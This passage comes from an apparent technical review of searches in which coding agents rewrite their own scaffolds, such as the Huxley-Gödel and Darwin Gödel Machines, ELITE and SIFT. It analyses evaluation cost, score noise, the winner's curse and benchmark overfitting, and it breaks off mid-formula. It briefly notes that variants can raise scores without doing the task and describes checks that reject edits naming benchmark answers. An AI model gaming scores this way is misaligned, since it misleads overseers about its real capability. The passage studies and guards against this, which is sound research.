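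Each method also made its predictions on the tree it had grown. The Huxley-Gödel Machine creates more children in lineages with high estimates, and a lineage with more children has more chances to get a high score, including by luck. The search itself may therefore have produced part of the correlation. A fairer test would use one fixed set of agents, calculate all three predictions for them, and then give every agent the same number of new descendants.

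Wang and colleagues also compared the complete systems, giving each the same initial agent and 800 task evaluations. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the changes and the smaller GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. On Polyglot, two sizes of the open model Qwen3-Coder filled these two roles.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
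| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The gap between the last two systems is two tasks on SWE-bench and about two on Polyglot. Each system was run only once, so luck could easily explain the gap. Luck could less easily explain the large reduction in CPU-hours, but that reduction probably comes mostly from running asynchronously and testing one task at a time, so it is weak evidence for the lineage estimate.

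No reported experiment replaces the lineage estimate with each agent's own score while keeping everything else the same. That would be the most useful experiment to add, because the Huxley-Gödel Machine differs from its predecessor in at least four ways: how it chooses parents, allocates tests, schedules work and picks the final agent.

Running tests asynchronously makes a new agent look too good at first, because agents finish easy tasks sooner than hard ones. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks, after which their success rates dropped quickly. The effect had almost disappeared once an agent had taken 50 tests, but in a run of 800 tests the average agent gets only about 15.

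A larger run used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 evaluations. The score with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, a gain of 41 tasks. At the time, this was the best result on the benchmark's leaderboard among agents using that model. Because the search had chosen the agent on those same tasks, the researchers also tested it on 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite that the search had not used. It solved 40.1% of them, against 34.8% for the initial agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed system, with the same base model.

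The evolved agent scored about five points higher than the initial agent on unseen tasks, which suggests that the search found real improvements. It solved only one more task than SWE-agent, but matching a good human design is still a respectable result for an automatic search. Because this run wasn't compared with another search method, it shows that the whole system works but not that lineages are the right thing to measure.

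### The link to the Gödel machine

The paper also contains a theorem, which explains the second half of the system's name. It states that a search that knew every agent's true clade-metaproductivity could act exactly as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would, under four assumptions:

- Only the quality of the final agent matters.
- Trials are repeatable, so an agent's chance of solving a task does not depend on when it tries or what happened before.
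- Proofs are free.
- Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of the budget.

The proof relies on this simplified setting, in which the machine must keep either a parent or its child. The agent it keeps produces the next child, and the machine can never go back to the other, so every agent it can still reach is in the lineage of the one it keeps. The value of keeping an agent is therefore the expected quality of the final agent from its lineage, which is the definition of clade-metaproductivity. The best choice is to keep the agent with the higher clade-metaproductivity.

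Resettable sandboxes make the second assumption fairly realistic, as long as the model's provider doesn't change the model during the run. The last two assumptions are much less realistic. The original machine was impractical because proofs were difficult and took too many resources. Self-modifications also vary in length, and the theorem leaves out the resources needed for testing, which uses up the budget in practice.

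A more basic problem is that the machine in the theorem can never return to an agent it has rejected, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine can return to any agent in its archive. The right quantity for that kind of search is how much a new child would improve the final result of the whole search, which may come from a lineage other than the child's. Wang and colleagues also define this quantity but set it aside as too broad to estimate.

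The practical estimate also differs because it is an average, while the theorem concerns a maximum. Suppose a lineage has one agent that solves 80% of its tasks and four that solve 10%. With ten tests each, the lineage estimate is 24%. If the good agent gets 50 tests and the others get five each, the estimate is 60%. Testing good agents more often moves the average towards the maximum, as Wang and colleagues intended, but the estimate still depends on how the search has distributed its tests. The theorem is therefore a good reason to consider descendants, but it doesn't guarantee that this formula evaluates them correctly.

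Giving a parent credit for its children can also hurt the search. *Organon* (2026) describes agents that set their own selection rules while they search. One agent ranked each lineage by the parent's score or its best child's, whichever was higher. A parent with a score of 1.13 then stayed ahead of another candidate with 2.85, and the rule produced the two worst results of its batch. After measuring this, the agent cut the weight of a parent's productivity to 5%. When a child is much better than its parent, it usually makes more sense to modify the child, but a rule that gives the parent too much credit keeps the search building on the parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's averaging makes this less likely, because a parent's estimate usually stays below that of its best child.

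Another agent in *Organon* chose parents from different niches, much as MAP-Elites does, and a third used about 18% of its selections to repair failed candidates. These agents settled on different rules for different tasks, which suggests that no single rule will suit every search.

### Sharing experience between lineages

All these rules choose one parent at a time, and the child learns only from that parent's history. If one lineage discovers a good search tool and another discovers a good way to run tests, no descendant gets both unless one lineage independently discovers the other's idea. Work on grids gives some reason to expect that ideas would transfer between lineages. Vassiliades and Mouret argue that the best solutions in different cells tend to share much of their underlying design, even though they behave differently.

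Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, make a group of parents the unit of selection. In their experiments, the group had two members. The system ranks the archive by

score × √novelty

and takes the top two, with no random draw. To measure novelty, it lists which test tasks each agent solved and compares the lists. An agent is novel if its list differs from those of its four nearest neighbors. This does a similar job to a MAP-Elites grid, but nobody has to choose the features in advance.

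Novelty can strongly influence which agents are selected, although Weng and colleagues describe its influence as mild. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has a novelty of 0.04 gets a selection score of 0.10, while one that solves 40% and has a novelty of 0.36 gets 0.24.

The two parents then pool their records: the code changes that produced them, an attempt at an unsolved task, the log of that attempt and its result. Each parent reads the whole pool before it writes a child, so it can copy a useful tool from the other parent.

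On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent solved 71.0% of tasks. The researchers also reran the Darwin Gödel Machine with the same number of agents and the same sequence of models, and it scored 56.7%. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also scored 56.7%, but in a different experiment with different models.

The SWE-bench comparison may not be quite fair, because the two scores seem to come from different sets of tasks. A score of 71.0% corresponds to 355 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and is impossible on a set of 60. A score of 56.7% corresponds to 34 of 60 tasks and is impossible on 500. The Polyglot scores both fit a set of 60 tasks, and the gap of 12 tasks between them is harder to attribute to chance.

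Sharing seems to have spread ideas. The best agent from the group search had eight of nine important tools that appeared during the SWE-bench runs, and the best from the Darwin Gödel Machine had five. The other four had appeared in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, but in branches that never led to its best agent. The best agent from the group search drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with nine for the best from the Darwin Gödel Machine.

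Weng and colleagues also planted bugs in agents' scaffolds. On average, groups repaired them in 1.4 rounds, while single lineages took 5. Every group included a healthy agent to learn from, so the result mostly confirms that a working example helps.

The experiments changed both how parents were chosen and how records were shared, so they can't show how much each change contributed. A full SWE-bench run cost about $13,000 with either method, which explains why nobody repeated the experiments with one change at a time.

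*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rules for choosing parents and deciding when to test, but changes what the model sees when it writes an edit. Some edits still start from a single failure. Others start from one agent's failed attempts at two different tasks, which may reveal a shared weakness. The rest compare attempts at the same task by agents from two lineages, ideally one that failed and one that succeeded. The failing agent reads the record of the other's attempt, but not its code, and adapts the useful behavior to its own program.

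Comparing failures can narrow down their cause. Suppose a task needs five abilities and an agent fails it because it lacks one of them. A guess about which one is missing has a 1 in 5 chance of being right. If the agent also fails a second task for the same reason, and the tasks have only two of those abilities in common, the chance rises to 1 in 2. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this and confirm it in simulations, but the proof assumes that the comparison is sound. Comparing two failures with unrelated causes would mislead the model.

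The comparisons use records already in the archive, so they need no extra tests. They require agents from different lineages to have attempted the same tasks, so the system gives priority to tasks that some agent has failed. This could distort the lineage estimates, because agents that face more of these hard tasks will look worse than they are.

With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, and 200 task evaluations per search, the results were:

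| Test | Initial agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agent evolved on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, agent evolved on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

Both searches created 24 children, so the average agent had only about eight tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the new system leads by three tasks, which is weak evidence. On Polyglot it leads by about nine, and the same agent also did better on two benchmarks not used in its evolution. Together, these results reasonably support the idea that richer evidence leads to better edits.

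The ablation is harder to interpret. The Polyglot score was 79.7% without comparisons between tasks and 74.6% without comparisons between lineages. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has neither, scored 77.9%. Each kind of comparison alone therefore added little or nothing, while the two together added 15 points. They may depend on each other, but Liu and colleagues give no mechanism that would explain so large an effect. A lucky run of the full system would produce the same pattern, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how often they could repeat the experiments.

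## What evaluation costs and how precise a score is

Testing M variants on N tasks takes M × N task evaluations, which make up most of the cost of a search over agent scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 SWE-bench task evaluations in the Darwin Gödel Machine cost $350, or $5.83 each. At that price, testing 80 children on 60 tasks each would cost $28,000. The actual run took two weeks and cost less, about $22,000, because 39 of the 80 children failed the ten-task screening and were not tested further.

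Testing the 41 working children on their first 60 tasks cost about $14,400, or two thirds of the total. The rest went to screening the broken children, testing the best children on 140 more tasks and writing the changes. The versions without self-modification or without an archive cost less, about $10,000 each, probably because only 26 of their children got past the screening and needed further testing.

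### What a run costs in 2026

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) reran the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine with two inexpensive models to compare them with their own method, ELITE, which runs no test tasks during the search (*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*). The table also includes SIFT, which reduces testing by having a language model compare the variants' code (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026, *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*).

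| Search | Model attempting the tasks | Benchmark | Task evaluations | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | SWE-bench Verified | Roughly 3,000 | $22,000 | 2 weeks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, rerun | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro | 810 | $45 | 43 hours |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, rerun | Qwen-3.7-Plus | SWE-bench Pro | 820 | $125 | 48 hours |
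| Huxley-Gödel Machine, rerun | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro | 800 | $30 | 16 hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, rerun | Qwen-3.7-Plus | SWE-bench Pro | 800 | $90 | 20 hours |
| ELITE | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None during the search | 0 | $8 | 5 hours |
| ELITE | Qwen-3.7-Plus | None during the search | 0 | $20 | 7 hours |
| SIFT, 30 children | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Polyglot | – | $34 | 7 hours |
| SIFT, 20 children | o3-mini | Polyglot | – | $87 | 2 hours |

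The cost of a Darwin Gödel Machine run fell by a factor of nearly 500 between the original and a rerun. The rerun had about a quarter as many task evaluations, and almost all the rest of the saving came from cheaper tokens. Each evaluation in the rerun cost about six cents, including the cost of writing the variants. The agents used many tokens, 2.9 billion in total or about 3.6 million per evaluation, but a million tokens cost only 1.6 cents on average.

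The two runs are not equivalent, however. The rerun used SWE-bench Pro, where the initial agent already solved 60% of tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while the original agent started at 20% on SWE-bench Verified. The rerun was also shorter. At the reported rate of 0.58 self-modifications an hour, it made about 25 attempts at a new child, compared with 80 in the original. Cost also depends on the model. The Qwen run used fewer tokens but cost almost three times as much. Some searches were still expensive in 2026, such as the group search by Weng and colleagues, which cost about $13,000.

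### How far a score can be off

Suppose a variant would solve a share *p* of all the tasks of some kind, and an operator tests it on N of them, drawn at random. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in its score, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

When two variants are tested on separate random sets of tasks, both scores have sampling error, and the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 times that of a single score. The table gives the figures for variants that solve about half of their tasks.

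| Tasks per variant | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the difference | Cost per variant at $5.83 a task | Cost per variant at 5.6 cents a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 22.4 points | $58 | $0.56 |
| 60 | 6.5 points | 9.1 points | $350 | $3.33 |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 5.0 points | $1,167 | $11 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 3.2 points | $2,917 | $28 |
| 2,222 | 1.1 points | 1.5 points | $12,963 | $123 |

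Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. The last row gives the number of tasks needed for a three-point difference between two variants to equal two standard errors. At the original price, running that many tasks would cost about $13,000 per variant, more than half the cost of the whole Darwin Gödel Machine run. The Huxley-Gödel Machine led its predecessor by 3.4 points on 60 SWE-bench tasks, which is about a third of one standard error.

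Even with 2,222 tasks per variant, an operator who accepts a change only if the measured gap exceeds two standard errors will miss a true three-point gain half the time. Detecting that gain 84% of the time takes 5,000 tasks per variant, ten times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains.

The formula also assumes a random sample, which the Darwin Gödel Machine's 60 tasks are not. They come from only two projects, 35 from Django and 25 from Sphinx. An agent's score on them could differ from its score on the full benchmark by more than the formula predicts.

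### Comparing variants on the same tasks

Giving both variants the same tasks is the cheapest way to improve a comparison. If one variant happens to get easy tasks, so does the other, and the advantage cancels out. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, give the variance (the square of the standard error) of the difference between variants *a* and *b* on *k* shared tasks:

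Var(difference) = (σₐ² + σ_b² − 2σₐ_b)/k

Here σₐ² and σ_b² are the variances of the two variants' results on a single task, and σₐ_b is the covariance, which is large when the variants tend to solve and fail the same tasks. The covariance is zero when the variants are tested on separate tasks.

When each task is scored as solved or failed, only the tasks on which two variants disagree affect the comparison. If the variants are close, separating them by two standard errors takes about 4d/Δ² tasks, where d is the share of tasks on which they disagree and Δ is the true gap. Two unrelated variants that each solve half their tasks disagree on 50% of them, which gives the 2,222 tasks in the table. A parent and child share most of their code and might disagree on only 20%. If so, separating them would take 889 tasks each, or about $5,200 per variant at the original price.

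Testing variants on the same tasks can't remove all the noise, because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Fu and colleagues ran each of four agents several times on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks, and their scores typically varied by three to four points from run to run. Variation of 3.5 points implies that two runs of the same agent would have different outcomes on about 15% of the tasks. If variants are at least that noisy, detecting a three-point gap between them would still take about 650 shared tasks.

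Luo and colleagues measured how much sharing helps in practice. They took 24 completed searches in which every variant had attempted 300 tasks, then simulated searches that had only 60 of those results for most variants. The variants were scaffolds for answering questions, checking facts and following instructions. The table shows how often each method correctly ordered pairs of variants whose full scores were within three points of each other, a test on which guessing would be right half the time.

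| Choice of the 60 tasks | Close pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Random, different for each variant | 62.6% |
| Random, same for all | 64.9% |
| Informative, different for each variant | 67.4% |
| Informative, same for all | 73.2% |

A task is informative if some variants solve it and others fail, because it then helps to rank them. Sharing helped much more when the tasks were also informative. Even the best method got more than a quarter of close pairs wrong, but a search can tolerate many such mistakes. When actual searches tested each variant on a random half of the 300 tasks, the final scaffolds averaged 69.1% with ShinkaEvolve and 68.9% with a second search system, AdaEvolve. When the searches used all 300 tasks for each variant, the averages were 69.7% and 70.9%.

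### The winner's curse

Choosing the highest score also selects for luck. If 80 variants each truly solve 50% of tasks, and each is tested on its own 60 tasks, the best-of-*n* calculation puts the highest score about 2.4 standard errors, or 16 points, above the average. The best variant would appear to solve 66% of tasks, although the search had improved nothing. With 200 tasks per variant, the exaggeration would still be nearly nine points.

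These figures apply when each variant is tested on a different sample of tasks. If all 80 variants attempt the same tasks, an easy set raises every score without favoring any one variant. Even then, with run-to-run variation of 3.5 points, the best of 80 identical agents would appear about 8.5 points better than the average.

Real variants differ in quality, so some of a high score is usually earned. If τ is the standard deviation of the variants' true success rates, the share of a variant's apparent lead that is real is on average

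τ²/(τ² + SE²)

If τ is four points and each variant is tested on 60 separate tasks, this fraction is 28%. A variant that scores 66% in a population averaging 50% would then have a true solve rate of about 54%.

In a SWE-bench search without a judge, for example, Fu and colleagues report that the top agent scored 51.7% during the search. On three more runs with the same 60 tasks, it scored 38.3%, 45.0% and 43.3%. Its average of 42.2% was only slightly better than the initial agent's single score of 40.0%. The second-ranked agent had scored 48.3% during the search and averaged 51.1% on its three repeats, so the search had ranked the two in the wrong order.

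The usual remedy is to retest a few finalists on fresh tasks. An agent's luck on the first tasks does not carry over to the new ones, so each finalist's new score is unbiased. Testing the best five of 80 variants on 200 new tasks adds 1,000 evaluations to the original 4,800. Choosing the best of the five by their new scores inflates the winner's score a little, by about four points if all five are equally good, so a trustworthy final figure requires testing the winner on another fresh set.

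Pooling the old and new results keeps some of the luck in the old ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score on 200 tasks includes the 60 tasks used to decide whether the agent got the larger test. If an agent's score on those 60 was 16 points too high, its pooled score would be about five points too high.

Luo and colleagues used these findings to build EvalAlloc, a method that does little evaluation during the search and more at the end. It tests the first ten variants on all 300 tasks and uses the results to find informative tasks. Each later variant attempts only 60 tasks, 54 of which are the same for all later variants. A statistical model estimates the missing results, and a final round tests the best variants further.

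On tasks not used in the search, EvalAlloc's scaffolds averaged 70.8% with ShinkaEvolve and 72.3% with AdaEvolve. Testing every variant in full gave 69.7% and 70.9%, and took about twice as many task evaluations. A lead of about a point over three runs is too small to show that EvalAlloc finds better scaffolds, but it seems to do as well with about half the testing. Removing the final round lowered its average with ShinkaEvolve by 1.7 points, and using random tasks instead of informative ones lowered it by 2.9.

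With ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc used 52% as many task evaluations as full testing and 65% as many tokens. The token savings were smaller because the informative tasks and the stronger variants both used more tokens than average.

### Staged tests

A staged test begins with a few tasks and continues only if the variant does well. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses stages of 10, 60 and 200 tasks on SWE-bench. To reach the last stage, a variant must solve more than 40% of its first 60 tasks and rank among the top two in the archive. Stopping 39 broken variants at ten tasks saved up to 1,950 task evaluations, or $11,400.

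Ten tasks are enough to identify a broken agent but too few to measure quality well. On Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues also used the first ten tasks to compare working agents, and ran the larger test only on those that solved more than 40%. An agent that solves half of such tasks on average would miss this threshold 38% of the time, and one that solves 30% would pass it 15% of the time. On SWE-bench, the first ten tasks all come from Django, so this screening would not catch a change that broke the agent only on other projects.

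Luo and colleagues tried a two-stage test that gave each variant 20% of the tasks and promoted those with scores in roughly the top quarter. It used a little over half as many task evaluations as full testing. The final scaffolds were on average 0.3 points worse than with full testing for ShinkaEvolve and 0.9 points worse for AdaEvolve. AdaEvolve did much worse on one reading-comprehension benchmark, where its final scaffolds scored 82.0% with the two-stage test and 88.4% with full testing.

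### Dropping weak variants early

Successive halving extends the same idea to a whole group of variants. It gives them all a small test, drops the weakest, gives the rest a larger test and repeats. In the version that Luo and colleagues used, 80 variants attempt 30 tasks each, the best 30 continue to a total of 60, the best 15 to 120 and the best eight to 300. This takes 5,640 task evaluations, compared with 24,000 for testing all 80 variants on all 300 tasks.

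The best variant is most at risk of being dropped at the first cut, where scores are least precise. Suppose one variant is five points better than 79 equally good others. If each variant is scored on its own 30 tasks, each score has a standard error of nine points, and the best variant has about a 41% chance of missing the top 30 and being permanently dropped. Scoring all variants on the same tasks reduces this risk, as does keeping more of them at the first cut.

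Successive halving also can't make up for a search that had no scores to guide it, because it can pick out a good variant only if the search has produced one. When Luo and colleagues withheld all test results until the search was over and then applied successive halving, the final scaffolds were worse than with full testing, by 2.0 points under ShinkaEvolve and 7.0 points under AdaEvolve.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine makes these decisions one task at a time, using Thompson sampling to give promising agents more tests. Fu and colleagues object that it draws tasks at random, so an agent can rise in the ranking because it got easy ones. SIFT instead tests agents on the same fixed set of tasks, so their scores can be compared directly.

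### Ranking variants by a model's judgment

SIFT adds a source of information that needs no test tasks. A language model, the judge, reads the source code of two agents and picks the one that it expects to perform better. It never sees the tasks or the scores. Each new child faces up to ten of the strongest agents so far, and SIFT combines all the results with the Bradley–Terry model, an old method for ranking players from their wins and losses:

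P(i beats j) = θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ)

The strengths θ are the values that best fit the recorded wins and losses. SIFT chooses parents by combining each agent's rank by strength with its rank by test score, and it gives less weight to agents it has already used often. A child can therefore become a parent before its tests have finished.

One comparison cost 4.4 cents with GPT-5.4 as the judge, so a full set of ten cost 44 cents. Testing the same child on 50 Polyglot tasks cost $6 and took about 60 times as much computing time.

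Across 50 agents from a Polyglot search, the rank correlation between the judge's ranking and the test scores was 0.68, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, the judge puts about three quarters of pairs in the right order. The correlation fell to 0.40 when the judge saw the initial agent and a list of changes instead of the complete files.

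Separating good agents from very good ones is harder. Fu and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-5 as judges on TerminalBench, a set of long tasks carried out in a command-line terminal. Overall, the two models' judgments correlated almost equally with the test scores, at 0.72 for GPT-5.4 and 0.71 for GPT-5. But among the five agents each judge rated highest, GPT-5 put only half of the ten pairs in the right order, while GPT-5.4 got all ten right. Ten pairs are too few to measure this well, but letting a weak judge make the final choice would be unwise.

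Reading an agent's code can reveal problems that a small test misses. In the TerminalBench search, the agent with the highest score had solved 19 of 50 tasks. The judge noticed that its main new feature, a check on its own answers, was off by default, and that its rewritten command tool lost its state between calls. On three full runs of the 89-task benchmark, this agent averaged 28.1%, slightly below the initial agent's 29.2%. The agent the judge preferred had solved 18 of the 50 tasks and averaged 36.7% on the full runs.

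The judge's benefit to the search as a whole is less certain. On Polyglot with o3-mini, SIFT reached 35.1% with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 29.8% with no judge. Three more runs with a judge scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, but Fu and colleagues report only one run without a judge. In addition, most of SIFT's speed comes from running everything asynchronously.

A judge may also narrow the search. Fu and colleagues found that their judge favored cautious changes over new mechanisms, and Zhou and colleagues warn that repeatedly favoring familiar edits can suppress the unusual lineages an archive is supposed to preserve. Relying on a judge alone is riskier. In one experiment by Ren and colleagues, a SIFT-style judge chose one child from each group of seven, and the search ran no test tasks. The final agent did well on SWE-bench Pro but scored 46% on Polyglot, where the initial agent had scored 64%.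 This was a single run, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Learning where to spend the budget

All the methods above use rules that stay fixed during the search. *EvoAlloc* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model revise the rules as results come in. The model reads each new variant and chooses a full test, a partial test where one exists, or no test. It follows a short written strategy, which it updates after every ten or so full results. Rejected variants have no score, so on its own the model would not learn when it had rejected a good one. EvoAlloc therefore gives a random 30% of rejected variants a full test.

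Dai and colleagues added this to ShinkaEvolve and compared it with the original, which tests every variant in full. The two tasks were to evolve scaffolds that help a small model solve 30 competition mathematics problems and to evolve programs that pack 26 circles into a square. The table shows how much testing it took for the average score of five runs to reach the original's final score.

| Task | Full tests, original | Full tests, EvoAlloc | Tokens, original | Tokens, EvoAlloc |
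|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics scaffolds | 69 | 28 | 89.8 million | 35.3 million |
| Circle packing | 148 | 26 | 6.1 million | 0.7 million |

These savings of 59% and 82% in full tests depend partly on the choice of target. ShinkaEvolve made its last small gains slowly, so the savings fall to 49% and 66% if the target is 95% of its total improvement. The figures also leave out the resources used to produce EvoAlloc's starting strategy, which was based on 50 examples from five earlier searches.

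EvoAlloc's final scaffolds averaged 39.6% on the mathematics problems, against 35.3% for the original with the same number of full tests. This difference could easily be luck, because EvoAlloc's five runs had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The winner's curse probably inflates both averages, because the search chose scaffolds by their scores on the same 30 problems. The circle-packing result is stronger, because its scoring has no random error and EvoAlloc's runs all ended with similar scores.

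A careful selection method can also use more compute than it saves by avoiding tests. Dai and colleagues tried RPM, which writes 15 variants for every full test and has a language model choose one in a knockout tournament. On circle packing, RPM reached the target with 67 full tests instead of 148, but used 41.4 million tokens instead of 6.1 million. The tests needed no language model, so running fewer of them saved little.

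EvoAlloc's random rechecks give an unusually direct measure of what selective testing misses. Of 132 rejected mathematics scaffolds that received a full test anyway, six set a new best score for their run. In circle packing, 22 of 296 did. The rechecks covered only about 30% of rejected variants, so the other 70% probably contained about 14 more new bests in mathematics (roughly three per run) and 51 in circle packing (roughly ten per run). Some of the new bests in mathematics were probably due to luck, but those in circle packing were real improvements that the search would have lost without the rechecks.

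The way EvoAlloc revises its strategy may make such losses more likely. It compares the old and new strategies on two variants that they would treat differently, and prefers the strategy that misses fewer new bests. If they tie, it prefers the one that uses fewer tests. New bests are rare, so two variants will seldom include one. All 21 revisions that EvoAlloc adopted won because they used fewer tests.

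## When a higher score is not a better system

Testing variants on more tasks reduces random error, and retesting the finalists on fresh tasks corrects most of the winner's curse. Neither helps when the score is misleading. A search can tailor its variants to one benchmark, and a variant can raise its score without doing the task. Some jobs, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic score.

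### Fitting the benchmark

ELITE, the search that Ren and colleagues compared with the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, can't tailor its variants to test scores because it never sees any. Each round has five steps:

1. A language model reads the current agent's source code and proposes seven improvements. Each proposal names a limitation in the code, a way to fix it and the conditions for calling the fix complete.
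2. Seven copies of the same parent receive one improvement each.
3. A script discards any copy that doesn't compile, can't load its tools or changes files it has no permission to change.
4. The model looks over the remaining copies, reads the full changes in one to three of them, and works out which features complement, duplicate or contradict each other.
5. Starting again from the parent, it writes one child that combines the compatible features. The child replaces the parent if it passes stricter checks, including a short trial of its main control flow. Otherwise the parent stays.

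In one round, a copy learned to report whether a command had failed but still timed out when the output was very long. Another copy could read 100,000 lines of output but didn't report failures. A child merged from the two did both. A search that can only keep whole variants would have had to choose between the two copies.

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine chose variants by their results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming jobs in real software projects. Ren and colleagues tested the final agents on those 60 tasks and on 50 tasks from each of two benchmarks that none of the searches had used. The table gives success rates, with the change from the initial agent in brackets. The DeepSeek figures are averages of three runs. With Qwen, ELITE had three runs and the other searches had one each.

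| Model | Search | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Initial agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| | Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% (+26.7) | 63.3% (−0.7) | 62.7% (−1.3) |
| | Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% (+28.3) | 65.3% (+1.3) | 64.7% (+0.7) |
| | ELITE | 85.6% (+25.6) | 73.3% (+9.3) | 69.3% (+5.3) |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | Initial agent | 33.3% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
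| | Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% (+16.7) | 54.0% (+6.0) | 50.0% (0.0) |
| | Huxley-Gödel Machine | 48.3% (+15.0) | 54.0% (+6.0) | 58.0% (+8.0) |
| | ELITE | 45.6% (+12.3) | 56.7% (+8.7) | 61.3% (+11.3) |

With DeepSeek, the two score-guided searches gained 27 to 28 points on the tasks they used for selection and almost nothing elsewhere. ELITE gained nearly as much on those tasks and also improved on the other two benchmarks. On both of these benchmarks, each of ELITE's three runs beat all six runs of the other searches, so luck in the search is unlikely to explain the difference. But the test sets are small. ELITE's average lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine on Polyglot is between two and three tasks, and it might not hold on another 50 tasks.

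The contrast is weaker with Qwen. Both score-guided searches improved on SWE-bench Verified, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained eight points on Polyglot. ELITE still scored highest on the two unused benchmarks, but by only 2.7 and 3.3 points.

Overfitting does not explain most of the 27-point gains, because ELITE gained 26 points on the same tasks without ever using the SWE-bench Pro results. The initial agent must have had real faults that mattered much more on SWE-bench Pro than on the other benchmarks. In one run, during the round that first replaced the initial agent, six of the seven copies, each with a single improvement, solved between 76.7% and 83.3% of the tasks.

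Ren and colleagues also ran altered versions of ELITE with DeepSeek. The first and last rows of the next table are averages of three runs, and each of the other rows comes from a single run.

| Version | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Tests all seven copies on 30 Pro tasks and keeps the best | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| A language model picks one copy | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
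| Makes one copy with one improvement and keeps it | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Puts all seven improvements into one child directly | 78.3% | 72.0% | 66.0% |
| No structured proposals | 85.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| No validity checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

The second row gives the best evidence of overfitting. The version in that row generates copies the way ELITE does but keeps the top scorer instead of merging. It did six points better on SWE-bench Pro and three and seven points worse on the other two benchmarks.

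The version in the fourth row used no scores and did no merging, yet it gained 22 points on SWE-bench Pro and nothing on the other benchmarks, just like the score-guided searches. A failure to transfer therefore does not prove that a search has fitted its benchmark. Merging may explain more of ELITE's advantage than the absence of scores does. Testing a version that merged features and used test scores would help separate the two effects.

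The last row shows that ELITE depends on its validity checks. Without them, the final agents did worse than the initial agent on all three benchmarks. The checks take little compute because they only test whether the program works, not how well it solves tasks.

ELITE also improved a better starting agent. With Claude Opus 5.5 and the established scaffold mini-swe-agent, one run raised the score from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, from 70% to 78% on SWE-bench Verified and from 72% to 78% on Polyglot.

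In the original Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, by contrast, the gains from score-guided search did transfer. The agent evolved on SWE-bench roughly doubled its score on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues also ran a search that used only Python exercises, and its best agent did about as well in other programming languages as one evolved on all of them. One possible reason is that the initial agent's crude editing tool limited the 2024 model on every kind of task, so fixing it helped everywhere. DeepSeek-V4-Flash already solved 64% of the tasks on both transfer benchmarks with the initial scaffold, which left fewer such faults to find.

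### Keeping the scores but trusting them less

Working at Google, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) took a less drastic approach in *RRSI*. Their search still uses test scores but borrows regularization from statistics, which means penalizing or limiting complexity so that a model fits the pattern in its data and not the noise.

Some of the limits apply to proposals. The number of separate edits in one variant may not exceed

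bₜ = b_min + (b_max − b_min) · ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

where t is the current round and T is the total number of rounds. If the limit starts at five and ends at one, it is three at the halfway point. Early variants can combine several changes, while later ones change so little that the search can tell which edit made the difference. The proposer also sees a record of ideas that have already failed. When progress stalls, it has to spend part of its budget on components that it has not yet changed.

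Other limits apply to selection. Before any test, a language model reads each change and rejects those that mention specific tasks, names or answers from the benchmark. The variant must then score at least S* − δ, where S* is the best score so far and δ is the amount by which the unchanged initial agent's score varied over repeated tests. If it beats the current agent by more than δ, its extra cost must also satisfy

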